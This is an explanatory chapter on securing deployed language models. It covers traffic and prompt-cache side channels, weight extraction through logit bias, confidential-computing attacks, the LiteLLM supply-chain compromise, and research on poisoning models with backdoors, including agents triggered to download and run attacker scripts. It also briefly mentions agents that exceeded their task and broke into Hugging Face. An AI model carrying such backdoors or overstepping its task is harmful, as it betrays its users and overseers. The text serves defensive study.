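The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then asked every model each version 100 times. They mixed these conversations with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers to pick out the ones about money laundering. They tested the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data.

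McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if there were 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could find 20% of the money-laundering conversations without flagging any others.

That result is less certain than it looks. The published figures fit tests with about 2,300 ordinary conversations each, so a single false alarm would have changed the estimate completely. With one false alarm per test, an eavesdropper would flag about 22 innocent conversations for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or warn that they are extrapolating and that real traffic may be messier. But the classifiers improved with more data, and an internet provider could collect far more than two researchers did and watch the same person for months. The test shows that topics leak, but it doesn't establish how many innocent people mass surveillance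 would flag.

McDonald and Bar Or also tested three fixes. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini, which the fixes helped less than they helped most other models. A score of 100% means the classifier ranked every conversation about money laundering above every conversation about something else.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more traffic |
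| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert fake messages at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Random text hides sizes but not timing. Sending several tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models in the simulations, but Alibaba's models already sent about four at a time and were still among the 17 vulnerable ones. Sending messages of equal size at a fixed rate would protect users much better, but it would add a lot of traffic and delay. As a compromise, a research system called NetShaper adjusts sizes and timing enough to give a differential privacy guarantee, which privacy engineers developed for datasets, to network traffic.

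The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while some other providers had declined or not replied. McDonald and Bar Or judge that Microsoft's fix, which adds random text, probably makes current attacks impractical, although the score in the table is still high.

The email vendor can handle short answers more simply by sending them in one piece. Anna would wait a second or two longer, and an eavesdropper would learn only the answer's total length and how long it took.

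Timing can also depend on the text itself. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than unusual text. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which an eavesdropper used these differences to tell prompts apart. The weakness resembles Spectre, a processor vulnerability that also leaks information through speculative work.

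### A quick reply to someone else's text

Before a model can write its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token, it computes intermediate results that it uses again when processing later tokens. In chat models these results depend only on the token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the server can store the results for those tokens and reuse them. Providers call this prompt caching. It lowers their costs and makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner.

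If all customers share one cache, a faster reply reveals that someone recently sent the same text. For example, a competitor who has seen a leaked draft of a company's announcement could send the draft's opening paragraphs to the service he believes the company uses. If the reply starts unusually quickly, someone has probably been using that service to work on the draft.

The match has to start at the first token. "The quick brown fox jumps" and "A quick brown fox jumps" differ only in the first word, so the server can't reuse anything. To learn about Anna's prompts, an attacker would have to reproduce everything before the part he is guessing, including the vendor's instructions. The risk is greatest for standard forms, where he knows all the wording up to one answer. His own guess also enters the cache, so he can usually test each guess only once until the stored results expire.

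Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* and ran it on 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. For comparison, they also sent new random prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and used a statistical test with a false-positive rate of one in 100 million.

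They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of these, at least one model had a cache shared among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within a customer's organisation.

A single timing shows whether a prompt was cached much less reliably than 250 timings do. On a scale where 1.00 means that the timings of cached and new prompts never overlap, single timings measured from the customer's side scored between 0.71 and 0.90. One provider, Replicate, scored 1.00 because its answers included the server's own timing. More than half of the services returned such timings, often in undocumented fields, and removing those fields would be an easy improvement.

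After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Separating caches applies the old principle of least common mechanism, under which users share as little machinery as possible. The email vendor can still keep some of the savings by sharing the stored results for its own standing instructions, which are the same for everyone, and keeping a separate cache for each employee's mail.

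Separating organisations may not be enough when customers reach a model through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers. If the gateway sends everyone's requests through one account, the provider treats them all as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (2026) audits gateways for this kind of leak and describes how an attacker could reconstruct a stored prompt token by token.

### Recovering a layer from ordinary answers

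Gu and colleagues also inferred from the timings that each token in OpenAI's embedding model depends only on earlier ones, which OpenAI had not made public. Only a model of this kind can reuse its work on a beginning that prompts share. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) went further and recovered model weights through the ordinary customer interface.

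They took the last layer, a table of weights, W, with one row of d numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. The earlier layers condense the whole text into a list of d numbers, called h. To score a token, the software multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in h and adds up the results. In matrix notation, the list of all scores is z = W h. The software then turns the scores into probabilities.

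Here is a tiny model with four tokens and d = 2.

| Token | Row of W | Score when h = (3, 1) | Score when h = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 |

A customer who sees only the scores can notice that C's score is always A's plus B's, and that D's is always twice A's minus B's. Only two of the four scores can vary freely, so any third list of scores is a combination of the first two, such as their sum (4, 3, 7, 5). A matrix whose columns are these lists has rank 2, however many lists the customer collects. The customer can therefore learn d, the width of the model, by computing the rank.

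A real model may have tens of thousands of tokens and a width of one or two thousand. The attacker sends prompts until he can build each new list of scores from earlier ones. Rounding makes the match slightly inexact, so he looks for the point where the remaining differences suddenly become tiny.

He can also recover W from the relations between scores, though not uniquely. Doubling a column of W and halving the matching number in h leaves every score the same, so an outsider can't tell the two versions apart.

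Commercial interfaces usually showed probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but some also let customers raise the score of any token to steer the model's wording. An attacker could raise an unlikely token's score until it appeared among the most likely, read its probability, and correct for the increase. By repeating this for each token, the attacker could build the full list of scores.

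Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for less than $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. A provider can do this by refusing to raise token scores and display probabilities in the same request, which inconveniences only the few customers who need both.

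The attack recovers only a small part of a large model. The layers underneath include nonlinear steps, so the same simple relations don't hold there. A competitor would probably get a working imitation more easily by training a substitute on the model's answers, and a thief who wants the exact model would try to copy the file of weights. But the result shows that an interface can reveal exact weights even when each of its features seems harmless.

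### Checking which software handles a request

Besides the risk of a copied file, running a model on someone else's computers lets their owner read the prompts. An assistant's vendor may promise not to store them, but customers normally can't check. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of a server that distributes incoming traffic and starts recording thousands of users' requests while engineers investigate a fault. Messaging apps avoid this problem because only the sender and recipient hold the keys, but a language model has to work on the unencrypted text.

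Confidential computing tries to keep that text from the machine's owner. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the machine's operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel and NVIDIA chips do this together. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has, and the connection to the graphics processors, which do most of the model's calculations, is encrypted too. This protects the prompts, answers and weights while the model runs.

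Users also need to know that they are connected to such a machine. They find out through attestation:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The graphics processor supplies a report of its own.
3. The user's device checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
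4. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request with a key that only the checked software can use.

This takes the cloud company's administrators and most of its software out of the trusted computing base, but the chip makers and the protected program stay in it. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. An email assistant that follows instructions planted by a stranger will still follow them inside a protected area. Anyone watching the network can still measure the lengths of its messages.

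Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, adds a way for outsiders to check which software a fingerprint stands for. Apple publishes the software for every production version and records its fingerprint in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. An iPhone sends a request only to machines whose fingerprint is in the log. Apple could still approve a harmful version, and outsiders might not discover it at once because Apple has up to 90 days to publish the software. But they would eventually have evidence of it, which Saltzer and Schroeder called compromise recording. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes source code and a simulated machine that outside researchers can use for these checks.

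The machines also have no remote login or general logging. Only specific measurements that Apple has approved in advance can leave them, and they delete a user's data once they have answered. The email vendor could not easily limit its logging this strictly, because an investigator who later needed to trace a stolen message would find very little.

Apple's threat model includes an attacker who gets physical access to a machine and breaks some of its protection. Apple photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, and checks the server again at the data centre. It also tries to stop an attacker from using one compromised machine to target a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, the request carries a one-time pass that doesn't identify the user, and the device encrypts the request for only a few machines. An attacker who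 controlled one machine would see a small, random share of requests, and couldn't direct Anna's requests to that machine.

### Devices between the processor and its memory

Other confidential computing products generally exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, but starting in 2025 researchers showed that such attacks were cheap. Several teams built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM that used an interposer costing less than 50 euros. The interposer made two memory addresses refer to the same location, which let the researchers extract secrets from protected servers.

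For *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer for newer servers from second-hand equipment, spending less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for such a setup was around $170,000. Their attack works because these servers always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a certain address, an observer cannot decrypt the value but will see only two patterns there. Once he knows what one pattern means, he can read what is stored there from then on.

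The researchers wanted the key that an Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine. For each signature made with that key, the processor also needs a new secret number. It fills a small table with values an attacker can calculate, then reads entries chosen by successive pieces of that number. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the processor filled the table, and recognised the entries when it read them back. This gave them the secret number piece by piece, and they could then calculate the key from that number and a single signature with simple arithmetic.

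With the key, they could sign a report certifying any machine as protected. They could also present an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. They ran programs on graphics processors with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's check.

Intel and AMD both said that their protections do not cover physical attacks like this one. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD adds that it plans no fix. Intel told the researchers that a software update could not change how its existing processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write but protected much less memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel dropped that design partly because it was slow, and a hardware fix is not realistic for now.

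In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an interposer that blocks memory writes instead of reading the memory. The device makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error message from the processor. The old data still decrypt correctly, so the processor treats them as current. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to switch a protected program into debugging mode and to forge attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* put the cost at under $200. The attacker also needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the server.

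Some attacks on these systems need no circuit board. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a dishonest cloud company could have read protected memory on AMD servers and forged attestation reports by changing only the software that starts the machine. AMD's security notice lists firmware updates, so this flaw can be patched much like an ordinary bug. The interposer attacks resemble the unpatchable flaws that Sinha and colleagues discussed, because the weakness is in chips already installed in data centres.

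### Who owns the machine

These attacks matter most when the user doesn't know where the machine is. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a home computer that passes attestation, and the person most likely to attack such a computer is its owner. The email vendor would more likely rent machines in a large cloud company's data centre. An attacker there would need an insider who can open the server, whereas without confidential computing a stolen administrator password might be enough.

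The user has to know which case applies, and can't learn this from attestation alone. Intel advises users to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and says owners can prove which machines are theirs. Several blockchain projects have begun to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only listed processors.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related weakness in the method that combines attestation with TLS, based on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then divert the connection, so that the client encrypts its data for a compromised machine. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI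 was among the affected systems.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA graphics processors and the same Intel technology that Chuang and colleagues had broken. Apple spreads requests thinly across machines so that an attacker who breaks one gains little. A stolen key could be especially harmful there because the attacker could use it to make many false machines look trustworthy.

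Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures that should help. A public ledger lists every Google machine in the system, so the system should reject a key from a processor bought second-hand. For components that could leak users' data, attestation must also use keys from at least two independent manufacturers, so breaking one manufacturer's keys would not be enough. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

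## Checking where code, weights and training data came from

Attestation identifies the program on a server, but much of that program is other people's work. The email vendor installs software packages that strangers maintain, starts from a model that another company trained, and fine-tunes it on mail that anyone could have sent. An attacker who tampers with one of these before it reaches the vendor doesn't have to break into the vendor's systems. The vendor can check all three, but it can prove less about weights than about code, and less still about training data.

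### Two bad releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets developers use hundreds of language models through one interface. Programmers usually install it from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that contained code for stealing passwords and keys.

LiteLLM's public source code was clean. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the attacker apparently bypassed the company's build system and uploaded the compromised packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM suspects that the attack began with Trivy, the security scanner in its build system. The advisory that Openwall (2026) reproduces states as fact that an exploited copy of Trivy exposed an access token.

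The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that programmers use to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program imported the package, but 1.82.8 was worse because it added a file of a type that Python reads whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

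LiteLLM says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes. The security alert *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, nearly three hours. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their machines, so it is safer to assume the longer period. Some victims may never have heard of LiteLLM, because other AI packages install it automatically and accept the newest version.

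Established practice has several checks for this kind of attack.

| Check | What it shows | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Install only an exact, listed version | The version is the one the customer chose earlier | Kept the bad versions out of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program |
| Compare the package with the public source | Nobody added code between the source and the package | Would have exposed the malware |
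| Verify a signature made by the build system | The package came from that system | Would have failed, unless the attacker also had the signing key |
| Scan for known malware | Nothing matches an earlier attack | Little use until someone had analysed this one |

After the attack, LiteLLM compared its published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source and found them clean. It also began signing its Docker images, although the attacker had used the PyPI packages. Its new build system separates the stages of a release more strictly, which may help more than the signatures. A scanner has to read the code but does not need the token that publishes it, so under the principle of least privilege it should not have that token.

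### Weight files that run code

Loading a file of model weights can be unsafe, even though weights are only numbers. Developers who use PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, long shared weights in pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction makes Python find a named function and call it with given arguments. Pickle has this instruction because some objects need a function call to be rebuilt.

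The file's author chooses the function, however, so an attacker can name the one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command that downloads malware. Python runs the command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The rest of the file can hold valid weights, so the model can still work normally afterwards.

Hugging Face's safetensors format leaves out the instructions. The file starts with the length of a header, and the header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is raw numbers that the software copies into memory. The format gives an attacker no way to request a function call, so, as with a parameterised query, the protection doesn't depend on recognising malicious input. Newer versions of PyTorch take a weaker approach by default. They let pickle files call only functions on a short list, which is safe as long as nobody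 finds a dangerous use for one of them.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. A downloaded model usually comes with a token list and a template that formats the conversation for the model, and some models include Python code. An attacker who edited the template could add an instruction to every prompt without changing the weights.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, a developer computes a fingerprint of its files, as in attestation, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that a holder of the private key signed exactly these files. The email vendor can therefore download a model from any site and check that the site hasn't swapped it. It can also confirm that the model it is running today is the one it tested last month.

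A signature doesn't show how a model behaves. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the poisoned weights will still have a valid signature. Software signatures have the same limitation, but a customer can read the source code, build the program from it and compare the result with the signed version. Neither check is practical for weights, because nobody can read them and retraining on the same data doesn't reproduce them.

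Buyers could still learn something from a signed record of the data and earlier model a developer started from, and some security standards now call for one. In practice, even basic descriptions are often missing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the usual short description of a model, and fewer than a fifth of those cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Appel also found that existing documentation standards leave out security.

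### The 250-document experiment

Developers pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and then use post-training to turn the model into an assistant. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to plant text in the pretraining data.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption on 72 models trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models got proportionally more text, and trained the two smaller sizes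 on half and double that amount as well. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this harmless backdoor would write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this backdoor partly because they could measure it without any post-training.

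The researchers gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough for any size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

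The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

This matters to the email vendor because a stranger could send 90 emails to a customer who ticked the consent box. Differential privacy applied to each message at ε = 2 would give no useful protection, because the factor e^ε becomes e^180 for a group of 90 messages. If the vendor instead treated all mail from one sender as a single record, the sender could make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. A backdoor that would almost never arise by accident would then still be very unlikely, unless the attacker used many addresses.

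### Why a fixed number changes the threat model

The documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, the two assumptions give very different estimates of how much an attacker has to write.

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed if the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (the 600-million-weight model) | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (the 13-billion-weight model) | About 155,000 | 250 |
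| 13 trillion tokens (the amount used for VaultGemma) | About 7.7 million | 250, if the pattern continues that far |

Collecting more text makes a developer safer if attackers need to poison a fixed share of the dataset, since few people could get millions of pages into it. If they need a fixed number of poisoned documents, more clean text doesn't protect the developer, and a larger collection gives attackers more places to plant them. Filtering also becomes harder, because an attacker can make up for a filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents by planting 2,500 instead of 250.

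One likely reason is that the strange trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so nothing in the clean text contradicts the backdoor. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't show that the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a small test on a model with the German backdoor, they added 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. Those examples didn't include the trigger, but they corrected exactly the behaviour the attacker had chosen, which a real developer would have to guess.

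### Getting the documents in

Anthropic thinks it is harder for an attacker to get any chosen page into a developer's dataset than to write more pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies.

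- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.13% for a page picked at random, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to poison 250. Automated commenting could post that many comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 by the same figures. But some sites block bots or delete spam, which Graf and colleagues didn't test because they posted nothing on real sites.

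The 250 figure may not apply here, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the earlier experiment. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

An ordinary integrity check does help with some datasets. Some developers distribute only a list of web addresses, and earlier researchers showed that an attacker could buy expired addresses from such a list and put new content there. If the list includes a fingerprint of each file, the changed file fails the check. But the check can't help if the file was already poisoned when the developer first collected it.

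### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model.

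Most of the successful poison stated the rule in ordinary prose. In one document, for example, a programmer described a routine repair and mentioned in passing that a certain folder now required the command. Poison that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent was much less effective.

One kind of trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a machine at the targeted company might already have. In the table, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

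| Weights | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. But poisoning 0.1% of this dataset takes about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters. So 250 documents is probably not a general threshold, and training a model to take harmful actions may require many more documents than training it to produce gibberish. The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, because all three sizes of model trained on the same amount of text.

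Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Pretraining a model with 1.3 billion weights on the comments raised its preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after post-training. More of the increase remained in smaller models. The planted comments were questions with answers, much like the imitation conversations that mostly failed for Hu and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

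### Thompson's compiler

Security researchers have known since at least 1984 that inspecting what a program was built from may not reveal a hidden behaviour. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide one in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. The C compiler was itself written in C, so the previous version compiled each new one.

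1. He changed the compiler so that when it translated Unix's login program, it added a password known to him.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. So he added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the result.
3. He translated this altered source once, installed the resulting compiler and restored the original source.

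From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program. The source code contained no trace of either change.

A poisoned model resembles Thompson's compiler in that a rare input triggers the hidden behaviour, ordinary tests don't reveal it, and it can survive later clean training. But Thompson's change copied itself into each new version of the compiler, while a model's backdoor lasts only if later training happens not to remove it. The backdoor is also less reliable than Thompson's password, which would work every time.

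Diverse double-compiling can detect the compiler attack. A note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions the method, which comes from a doctoral dissertation. The investigator compiles the compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. A hidden change would show up as a difference, unless both compilers contained the same one.

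An investigator can't verify a language model by retraining it and comparing the weights, because even two clean training runs don't produce weights that match bit for bit. She could compare how the two models behave, but only on the inputs she thinks to try.

### Looking for a hidden behaviour

Ordinary testing does little to detect backdoors. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks. At the largest model size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the backdoor command.

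Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Some of Souly and colleagues' experiments used a trigger of three made-up words. Even if an attacker chose three words from a list of 50,000, testing all 125 trillion combinations at a million a second would take about four years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

Souly and colleagues describe five kinds of defence that try to do better:

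- Input inspection looks for odd text that might be a trigger, but ordinary text has plenty of oddities, and a normal file path isn't odd at all.
- Input synthesis tries to reconstruct the trigger, for example by finding suspicious parts of the model and generating text that activates them.
- Input modification changes the wording so that the trigger no longer matches. It fails if the trigger depends on the meaning and the new wording preserves it.
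- Model reconstruction retrains the model on clean data or removes suspicious parts, which can be ineffective for large models.
- Model inspection trains a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

These methods can find or weaken some backdoors, mostly simple ones, but none can show that a model has no backdoor. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which researchers put backdoors in Anthropic models and found that the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

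Anthropic regards poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the developer can inspect them afterwards, whereas in prompt injection the attacker moves last. This advantage is limited because the developer doesn't know what to look for. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that inspection can also mislead. A model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples alone may not learn the backdoor, but the same examples can reliably create it when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples let the model learn that the trigger distinguishes the poisoned ones. The email vendor therefore can't show that a batch of suspicious messages is safe by training a test model on those messages alone.

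Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does, by limiting its permissions and checking risky actions before they run, as the email assistant's tool runner does. But a model poisoned to favour one supplier can recommend that supplier whenever Anna asks for a comparison. She then places the order herself, so the tool runner never receives a request it could block.

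## How security standards absorb machine learning

Few companies that buy the email assistant could test a model for backdoors or check a privacy guarantee themselves. They are more likely to ask which security standard the vendor follows, as auditors often do. Standards bodies already had long lists of requirements for ordinary computer systems, and have had to decide which of those requirements still work for machine learning.

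### Adapting NIST's control catalogue

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls. Each has an identifier and a short requirement; AC-06, for example, covers least privilege. Organisations start from a baseline that depends on how much harm a failure would do, and adjust it. An overlay is a ready-made adjustment for one kind of system. It can add or reword controls, fill in blanks such as how often to scan for flaws, or include advice.

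NIST started work on overlays for AI in 2025. Commenters had asked it to extend existing frameworks and not "re-invent" the wheel, according to feedback NIST (2025) presented at a workshop that April. NIST also argues for this approach on technical grounds, since the security of an AI system depends heavily on the computers and networks it runs on. EchoLeak supports this argument because it relied partly on ordinary web weaknesses.

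The project is running late. NIST hoped to publish a draft overlay soon after October 2025. In January 2026 it published only an outline, promising the first full drafts by June and final versions in 2027. In May, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a NIST manager expected the overlay for predictive AI (models that sort or forecast) that summer and the one for agents by early autumn. But as of its 20 October 2026 update, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), still offered only the January outline.

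That update also changed the project's name. An executive order of 29 September requires US government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", though NIST has not changed its earlier documents. Participants at NIST's January workshop had raised the need for consistent AI terminology (NIST).

### One control reused, another extended

The outline from NIST (2026) covers predictive AI and works through 11 controls as examples. It keeps each control's original requirement, suggests how often to scan for one of them, and otherwise adds only advice on applying the controls to a model. It assumes an organisation already follows the baseline for moderate-impact systems, but six of the 11 controls are outside that baseline. So far, the overlay mostly selects existing controls that many organisations had not needed and explains what they mean for machine learning.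 NIST has asked reviewers whether it should also write new controls.

Least privilege carries over almost unchanged. The outline applies it to software as well as people, and suggests separate identities for the programs that train, run and monitor a model. Each identity should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computers. At the email vendor, a security engineer who has never trained a model could set up the training program to read mail only from customers who ticked the consent box, and the program that answers customers to read the weights but none of the training mail.

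This controls who can reach the model, but not what the model may do for Anna from one request to the next. Progent and CapLite address that second problem. NIST planned to cover agents in the last volume of the series.

The control for preventing exfiltration, SC-07(10), needed more work. In the general catalogue, it covers stopping data from crossing a network boundary, and its guidance includes watching for unusual traffic. The outline adds that a deployed model can reveal its training data through ordinary use. A network monitor would not detect a membership inference attack made this way.

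The outline therefore recommends testing the model itself, and testing it more often if its data are sensitive. It also recommends checking whether an attacker can feed in data that make extraction easier. It doesn't specify a test method or an acceptable level of leakage, so the vendor would have to choose both.

The control on detecting unauthorised commands, SI-03(08), may cause problems in later volumes. The outline advises checking incoming data for system commands in the way that software identifies SQL injection. That is reasonable for a model that reads sensor measurements, but one of the outline's two use cases is a system that screens CVs. If a language model does the screening, a CV could contain a hidden line, as in David C's example, and that line need not include any system command. NIST should therefore drop the comparison with SQL injection before it writes the volume on generative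 AI.

### A shared list of attacks

Each worked control in the outline refers to attacks in another NIST document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), last updated in March 2025. This taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive and generative AI by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and gives each kind an identifier. The least privilege control refers to poisoning attacks, and the exfiltration control refers to membership inference and several related attacks.

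The taxonomy discusses mitigations and their weaknesses but doesn't require anyone to use them. Keeping the two documents separate is useful because they can change at different speeds. Researchers may break a recommended defence within months of its publication, while the name of the attack stays the same. The mapping also lets an engineer see which attacks no control addresses, but not whether a control works against the attack it is mapped to.

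NIST plans larger changes to its incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warns in its report on a workshop with more than 400 participants that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI. NIST is considering splitting the guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also plans a separate document on highly capable agents that go beyond their assigned task during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

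The old procedures were written for failures of a system's security. An assistant can also harm people while every control works as intended, for example by giving wrong advice.

### The European baseline

ETSI, a European standards body, instead wrote a short list of requirements specifically for AI, published in April 2025 as technical specification TS 104 223. According to Cadzow, it grew out of a public consultation on a British code of practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that it has 13 principles and 72 separate items, covering a system from design to the end of its life.

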